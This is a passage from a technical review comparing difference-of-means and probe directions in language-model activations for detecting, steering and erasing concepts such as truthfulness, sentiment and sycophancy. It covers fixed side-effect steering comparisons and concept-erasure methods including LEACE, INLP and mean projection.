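A longer push usually changes the target behaviour more, but it also disturbs everything else more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at a fixed side effect instead of a fixed length. They measured the side effect on 200 neutral sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the push. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is zero if they are identical and grows as they become more different.

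For each model and concept, they pushed the activation along the difference of means by a tenth of the activation's length (a hundredth in Gemma) and used the side effect as the limit on K. The limits ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Turning a 50–50 prediction into a 53–47 one is a change of about 0.002 nats, so these pushes were gentle. They tested every direction at six strengths and interpolated its effect at the limit.

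Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give an approximation that shows what such a comparison rewards. Let r be the gradient of the behaviour measure with respect to the activation, and let F be the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small movement in each direction changes the model's predictions on neutral text. A small push of length a along w has an effect of about a(r·w) and a side effect of about ½a²(wᵀFw). Eliminating a gives

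effect ≈ √(2K) × (r·w) / √(wᵀFw)

This is the square root of Fisher's criterion, apart from a constant, with r in place of Δ and F in place of the within-class covariance S. It is largest at F⁻¹r, just as Fisher's criterion is largest at S⁻¹Δ. The best detector depends on how labelled activations vary, and the best steering direction depends on how later layers respond to a change, so there is no general reason for the two to coincide.

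Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, prove a related result for the last layer. They look for the activation that reaches a given probe score while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. For small changes, the solution is to multiply the probe's weights by F⁻¹ before adding them to the activation, with F computed for the current text.

A limit on K covers only the next token of neutral sentences, so two pushes held to the same limit may still disturb the actual task by different amounts. The exact limit mattered little, however, as the best steering direction was still at 3τ or beyond in all six cases when the limit was set from a quarter to four times its original value.

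### Where each use peaks

For each use, the table gives the range of λ whose results are within one standard error of the best. The last two columns show a direction's steering effect divided by that of the difference of means. To measure the gain from an intermediate direction fairly, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Relative effect at λ = τ | Relative effect at the chosen λ |
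|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| | Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| | Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| | Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 |

AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 at the detection peak but 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. Gemma had the lowest values, 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Its difference of means still steered the model, with an effect on truthfulness close to Qwen's. A direction can therefore change a model's behaviour even when it is almost useless for detection.

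For truthfulness, the direction at τ is at or near the detection peak, but it steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to require a gain of at least 10% with a 95% interval above zero, and no intermediate direction met both conditions. The closest result was a gain of 9.6% on Qwen.

For sentiment, by contrast, the best detecting direction steered about as well as the difference of means (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and the chosen intermediate direction gained 27% to 56%. A developer who wanted one vector for both detection and steering would lose little with sentiment but a great deal with truthfulness.

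Sadeghi and Becker repeated the tests at ten depths in each model, with a coarser grid of six directions. Steering worked best along directions nearer the difference of means in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering along the difference of means did not make the model more truthful. Their rule allowed the best ranges for detection and steering to overlap, but the ranges were separate in 55 of the other 59 combinations.

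For truthfulness, the sweep gives weaker evidence that the difference of means is the best choice. An intermediate direction passed the 10% test at layers 16 and 18 of Llama, at six layers of Qwen and at one of Gemma. At layer 20 of Qwen, the direction at 10τ moved the answer margin by 0.302 nats, compared with 0.125 for the difference of means. The evidence for the difference of means was strongest at the middle layers where it steered truthfulness most.

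They also tried rotating the activation towards the direction instead of adding to it. The rotation reached the side-effect limit in only four of the six cases. In those four, the best direction for steering was again closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was, but it moved to between 3τ and 32τ. The rotation was stronger on some texts than on others, which may have favoured the intermediate directions.

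The two uses differed less clearly for a third concept, abstention. The researchers steered the models towards saying "I don't know" on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and counted how often this replaced uncertain errors, meaning wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when asked again. The difference of means raised abstention on these questions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The detecting direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points with the same side effect. These figures count actual answers, while the truthfulness and sentiment results are changes in probability that may leave the model's answer unchanged.

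### What happens when the texts match

In the main tests, the directions came from different texts than the steering prompts. The sentiment directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but the model was steered at the end of a prompt made from only 24 words and an unfinished sentence. For truthfulness, the steering prompts also included an instruction to answer literally and carefully. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the tests with matching texts:

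| Concept | Model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Relative effect at λ = τ | Relative effect at the chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| | Qwen | τ to 3τ | 100τ | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 3τ to 10τ | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 32τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| | Qwen | 3τ to 10τ | 32τ to 316τ | 0.34 | 1.31 |
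| | Gemma | 3τ | 10τ to the difference of means | 0.54 | 0.99 |

Steering still worked better with directions closer to the difference of means in every case. But the intermediate direction's gain for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. At τ, the sentiment directions now had only 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of means, much like the truthfulness directions in the main tests.

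This may be because the difference of means from full reviews contains features that have little to do with the steering prompt. A moderate covariance correction could remove some of these features, and matching the texts would leave fewer to remove. The shorter texts also lowered the best AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025, so matching was not the only change. People often steer on prompts unlike the texts that supplied the direction, so the unmatched results may be the better guide in those cases.

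Gemma's truthfulness result was the opposite. Even the direction at τ steered better than the difference of means, and the chosen direction had 1.87 times the effect of the difference of means. Most of this advantage arose because the effect of the difference of means fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats when the instruction was absent.

### Predicting the steering curve

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether a simple rule could explain these curves. Suppose the behaviour responds only to movement along Δ, and in proportion to it. Then

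effect of w(λ) / effect of Δ ≈ (permitted length along w(λ) / permitted length along Δ) × cos(w(λ), Δ)

The permitted length is the length at which a push reaches the side-effect limit. Near the detection peak, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as along Δ. A direction with a cosine of 0.25 and 1.5 times the length, for example, would have 0.38 times the effect. These are the predicted and measured ratios:

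| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.38, measured 0.21 | 0.74, measured 0.74 | 0.96, measured 1.00 |
| | Qwen | 0.33, measured 0.25 | 0.79, measured 0.80 | 1.11, measured 1.12 |
| | Gemma | 0.33, measured 0.64 | 0.53, measured 1.07 | 0.58, measured 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.59, measured 0.76 | 0.93, measured 1.21 | 1.12, measured 1.29 |
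| | Qwen | 0.63, measured 0.79 | 1.03, measured 1.42 | 1.19, measured 1.51 |
| | Gemma | 0.57, measured 1.00 | 0.83, measured 1.27 | 0.86, measured 1.16 |

For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the rule is accurate from 10τ upwards. Under the rule, an intermediate direction can steer better than Δ even if only movement along Δ matters, because a slight tilt barely lowers the cosine with Δ but can allow a longer push. For sentiment in Qwen at 100τ, this effect accounts for 19 points of the 51% gain. The other 32 points must come from something the rule leaves out, most likely movement perpendicular to Δ that also makes the output more positive.

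The rule fails most clearly in Gemma, where it predicts about half the measured effect for truthfulness. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's Δ that neither detects the concept nor steers it. That component lowers every other direction's cosine with Δ without making those directions worse for steering.

Across all 14 directions, the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. These correlations are weaker support than they look, because both curves equal 1 at Δ by definition and rise towards it from low values.

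Luo and colleagues found a much flatter relation between cosine and steering effect. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy with 960 random directions of three kinds, all at a side effect of about 0.1 nats, measured over 16 tokens. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 with the difference of means had 73% of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. Even nearly perpendicular directions had 29%. The much larger side effect may have brought the strongest pushes close to the maximum possible effect, which would flatten the relation. Still, a direction with a low cosine with the difference of means does not always steer weakly.

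### Carrying directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The map from the first model to the second converts a displacement directly. Converting a probe requires the transpose of the reverse map, because the new weights must score the second model's activations as the original weights would score the first model's.

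Across 12 combinations of concept, source model and target model, probes transferred from the source model to the target kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe. Transferred differences of means had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own difference of means. This share was lower than the probe's in 11 of the 12 combinations.

The two percentages are hard to compare because, near 1, AUROC changes little as the separation between classes changes. For Gaussian scores, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that loses a third of that separation still has an AUROC of 0.895, or 84% of its original margin above chance. When Sadeghi and Becker compared the separations instead, the probes kept 65% to 79%, and their lead held in nine of the 12 combinations. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering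 effect. The 12 combinations are not independent, since they came from only three models.

### Limits of the evidence

All the directions here come from the closed formula, and a trained probe's direction may differ from all of them. For example, the logistic directions of Herbster and colleagues were much closer to the difference of means than the best detecting directions here were. The results do suggest a problem with choosing a probe's penalty by its accuracy and then steering with its weights, as Gao and colleagues do in *RAPTOR*. If trained probes behave like the shrinkage family, a penalty stronger than the one chosen for accuracy would often give better steering. Nobody has yet measured the same curves for trained probes at a fixed side effect.

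The truthfulness results also depend on a single dataset for both fitting and testing. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer per question. A classifier given only six surface features of the answers, such as their length and number of negations, had an AUROC of 0.715. Without the negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. Sadeghi and Becker used longer lists of answers, for which the AUROC may differ, but their directions could have captured the same cues. If so, steering could raise the probability of the true answers by favouring negation, without making the model more truthful.

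They did not test their directions on other truthfulness data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a set of accurate and hallucinated answers, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Surface cues may explain part of that failure too. Namjoo and colleagues found that HaluEval's hallucinated answers to questions averaged 11.2 words, while its accurate answers averaged 2.3, so a probe that scored longer answers as more truthful would tend to rank the hallucinated answers above the accurate ones. The best λ for detecting truth in a new context could therefore differ a lot from τ, and would probably be larger if the new activations vary in ways that the TruthfulQA answers did not.

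## Removing a concept with each direction

Deleting a direction from the activations is, like steering, a causal test. If the direction represents the concept, deleting it should make the concept undetectable and change any behaviour that depends on the concept. Deleting the difference-of-means direction prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept in the data used to compute the means, whereas deleting a probe's weight direction usually leaves a difference between the classes that a new classifier can find. The effects on behaviour are less consistent, and a concept that linear classifiers cannot detect may still influence the model.

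### What each deletion leaves behind

To delete a direction u of length 1, one replaces each activation x with

x − (u·x)u

Deleting a unit direction u changes the gap between the class averages from Δ to Δ − (u·Δ)u. The remaining gap has length ‖Δ‖ sin α, where α is the angle between u and Δ, so it is zero only if the two are parallel. Deleting the difference of means therefore closes the gap, but deleting a probe's weights does so only when they are parallel to Δ. Judging by their low cosines with Δ, deleting one of Sadeghi and Becker's best directions for detection would leave 89% to 97% of the gap.

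In the city-size example, Δ is (4, 0) and the probe's direction is 33 degrees away from it. Deleting the probe's direction leaves a gap of (1.16, 1.82) between the class means. A new linear classifier can use this gap to reach an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.99 before the deletion. If the difference of means is deleted instead, a new linear classifier can reach at most 0.5.

### The LEACE theorem

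A concept is linearly guarded when no linear predictor of it has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that this holds if and only if the class averages are equal.

Both halves follow from steps in Belrose's steering argument for EleutherAI. Replacing each score with its class average cannot raise a convex loss. If the class averages are equal, the replacement gives every example the same score, so the original scores cannot beat the best constant. If the averages differ, then by Theorem 2 some score beats the best constant on logistic loss.

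The theorem concerns loss and doesn't cover ranking. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still have a high AUROC when the averages are equal. Suppose every false statement scores 0, while 90% of true statements score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, but a true statement scores higher than a false one in 90% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.9. A logistic probe trained on these scores would still give every statement the same probability.

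### Why LEACE uses an oblique projection

Many different edits make the class averages equal. Mean projection deletes the whole component along Δ, while LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the edit with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a concept with two classes, it replaces x with

x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·Δ)] Δ, where w = Σ⁻¹Δ

Here μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance of all the activations. When Σ is invertible, w points along the Fisher discriminant. LEACE thus uses the Fisher discriminant as a filter to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the difference of means, which is the concept's pattern. The projection is oblique because the two directions differ.

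In the city-size example, larger cities also have higher values on the horizontal axis. Mean projection deletes that axis completely, including the part due to city size. LEACE keeps the part that the vertical axis can predict. The table compares the edits, with each one applied to deviations from the overall average:

| Edit | Remaining gap | Best linear AUROC | Average squared change | One unit of city size, originally (0.6, 0.8) |
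|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the probe's direction | 2.15 | 0.69 | 3.9 | (0.54, 0.84) |
| Mean projection | 0 | 0.5 | 8.2 | (0, 0.8) |
| LEACE | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | (0.51, 0.8) |

Unlike steering with a probe's weights, LEACE uses the covariance correction only for the measurement, so the edit itself still runs along Δ.

### One projection or many

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the leftover gap by repeating the deletion, a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction of its weights from the data, and trains another classifier on what remains, until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label. Deleting several directions makes the class averages equal only if Δ is a linear combination of them, so the process can take many rounds.

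INLP was tested on GloVe vectors, which represent individual words, using the 7,500 most male-associated and the 7,500 most female-associated words. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but was only 49.3% accurate after 35 rounds of INLP.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments with mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They also looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words to see how much each method disturbed the other information in the vectors.

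| Measure | INLP | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| Male and female words: steps needed | 14 (accuracy 50.5%) | 1 (accuracy 50.6%) |
| Male, female and neutral words: steps needed | 12 (accuracy 34.9%) | 2 (accuracy 34.2%) |
| Neighbours changed, out of 120 | 43 | 8 |
| Accuracy of a nonlinear classifier afterwards | 85.0% | 81.6% |

The last two rows use the full 35 rounds of INLP. With more than two classes, mean projection and LEACE each need one direction fewer than the number of classes. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT, while INLP removed 360.

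Many directions can reveal gender, but projecting out just one, the difference of means, removes it linearly. Linear removal therefore doesn't require deleting all of the dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions that Ravfogel and colleagues concluded encode gender. Similarly, removing truth linearly may not require deleting all five perpendicular truth directions that Ying and colleagues found.

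In one test, the extra rounds of INLP raised the correlation between word-vector similarity and human similarity ratings from 0.373 to 0.489, compared with 0.385 for mean projection. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed 34 random directions after the mean projection, the correlation averaged 0.478, so most of INLP's gain came from reducing the number of dimensions rather than from removing more gender information.

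INLP did better than mean projection on one test, which used a BERT-based system to predict people's occupations from biographies. INLP reduced the accuracy gap between men and women by 64%, and mean projection reduced it by 52%. Outliers can also pull a class average away from most of its examples, so the classes remain easy to separate after mean projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a median-based version that limits this problem, but it is too slow to compute exactly in high dimensions.

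### Deleting correlated features

Removal can also delete features that the model needs for other tasks. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen with a maximum-margin probe even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. If a correlated feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary, using it widens the margin, so the probe gives it some weight. Deleting the probe's direction then damages that feature too.

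To test this, they trained task classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers did not learn to use it. Removing the concept should not have changed their accuracy. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP eventually reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the concept was correlated with the task labels in the data used for removal. On two tweet classification tasks, accuracy fell below 60%.

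Stopping INLP early could leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than it was before the removal. Kumar and colleagues found this in an experiment with synthetic text, where the concept was sentence length and they stopped INLP when task accuracy began to fall.

Mean projection and LEACE do not avoid this problem, because Δ includes every feature whose average differs between the classes. He et al. prove that some conflict is unavoidable. Suppose someone wants to erase statement probability but keep a gap of 4 units between true and false statements, and that 80% of probable statements are true but only 20% of improbable ones are. Even if probable and improbable statements with the same truth value had the same average activation, probable statements overall would average (0.8 − 0.2) × 4 = 2.4 units higher on the truth axis. A linear classifier could use this difference to predict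 probability, and removing the difference would require removing the truth gap as well.

He and colleagues therefore propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages separately within each task label. They tested it on chest X-rays, aiming to hide whether a patient had a chest tube but keep the diagnosis readable. With this version, a linear classifier recovered most of the diagnostic performance it had lost with ordinary LEACE.

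### Detection, steering and removal compared

*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares all three uses of both directions. It covers four model families and two behaviours, one of them sycophancy. The removal test deletes a direction from the activations and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In Llama-3, both directions detected sycophancy with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and steering more strongly against either one reduced sycophancy further. Deleting the difference of means also reduced sycophancy, but deleting the logistic direction had no detectable effect. One would expect this if the model responds to movement along Δ and the logistic direction covers only part of it.

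For the other behaviour, neither estimator was consistently better, and in one model only the logistic direction passed the removal test. The post attributes such failures of the difference of means to nuisance features in Δ. It checks for them by deleting the axis along which activations vary most within a class, recomputing Δ, and taking the cosine between the old and new versions. For sycophancy the cosine was 1.00, so Δ had almost no component along that axis. Δ could still contain a nuisance feature that varies little within each class, and statement probability may be such a feature.

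The post recommends using the original Δ when this cosine is at least 0.80 and the recomputed one otherwise, then running a removal test. A working direction existed in 17 of the 22 cases, and this rule found one in all 17. But the threshold came from the same cases, so how well it works on new ones is unknown. The post says every direction detected its behaviour well, yet its table lists an AUROC of 0.49 for one difference of means. The sycophancy result comes from a single model and needs repeating.

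### Why a direction can steer without being necessary

Suppose a model's truth score depends only on the component of its activations along Δ, and a probe's direction is 60 degrees away from Δ. Adding a vector along the probe's direction changes the score half as much as adding an equally long vector along Δ, so doubling its length makes up the difference. Deleting the probe's direction removes only cos² 60° = 25% of the gap in truth score between true and false statements, and deletion can't be scaled up to remove more. The remaining 75% may be enough to keep the model's behaviour unchanged.

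If the model instead reads truth along the direction of the probe's weights, deleting that direction removes the whole score from every activation. Deleting Δ in the same model makes the average score equal for true and false statements, but individual scores still vary with city size. The logistic direction can therefore be the better one to delete in some models.

A model may use a direction even if removing it leaves behaviour unchanged, because the concept may also be encoded at other tokens, or later layers may reconstruct it from what remains. A change in behaviour does not prove that the model was using the concept, because the removal may have damaged correlated features.

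One control compares the effect of removing a concept with the effect of random deletions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) uses this control in experiments that remove a linguistic property and measure how much worse a model does at its main task. In two of three cases, random deletions did more damage than INLP, so the drop in performance after INLP was not evidence that the model used the property. Random deletions never did more damage than mean projection or LEACE, and these two methods gave very similar results.

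### What linear removal misses

A nonlinear classifier can still detect a concept after a deletion has made the class averages equal. Suppose that, after the deletion, all false statements lie at 0 on some axis, while half the true ones lie at −2 and half at 2. Both classes average 0, but distance from 0 separates them perfectly. A network can compute this distance with two neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One neuron receives the value and the other its negative, and the next layer adds their outputs, which makes the concept linearly readable again.

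Fel and colleagues observed such a recovery in DINOv2, an image model. They used LEACE to remove information about the background of bird pictures at layer 9 while training the model. At that layer, the original linear detector had an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly trained one reached 0.59, but nonlinear detectors stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear detectors could detect the background again. The model may have adapted to the eraser during training, so an ordinary language model might not recover a concept as easily. EleutherAI warns in *Oracle LEACE* that a variant that uses each example's label during removal can increase the information available to nonlinear classifiers.

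The guarantee also holds only for the data used to estimate the averages. In the statement-probability example, Δ was (4, 3) for affirmative statements and (4, −3) for negated ones. Deleting the affirmative direction closes the gap for affirmative statements but leaves 96% of it for negated ones, so a concept that becomes unreadable in one context can stay almost fully readable in another.

Pooling the two contexts gives a Δ of (4, 0). Deleting this direction makes the averages of true and false statements equal over the combined data, but not within each context. True statements still average 3 units higher in probability than false ones among affirmative statements, and 3 units lower among negated ones. With a within-class variance of 1, a classifier trained on either context alone would still have an AUROC of 0.98.

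He and colleagues found the same kind of leftover information in real data. After they applied LEACE to the X-ray representations, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. An audit of all the patients together would have missed this, because its classifier predicted chest tubes less well than the diagnosis alone did.
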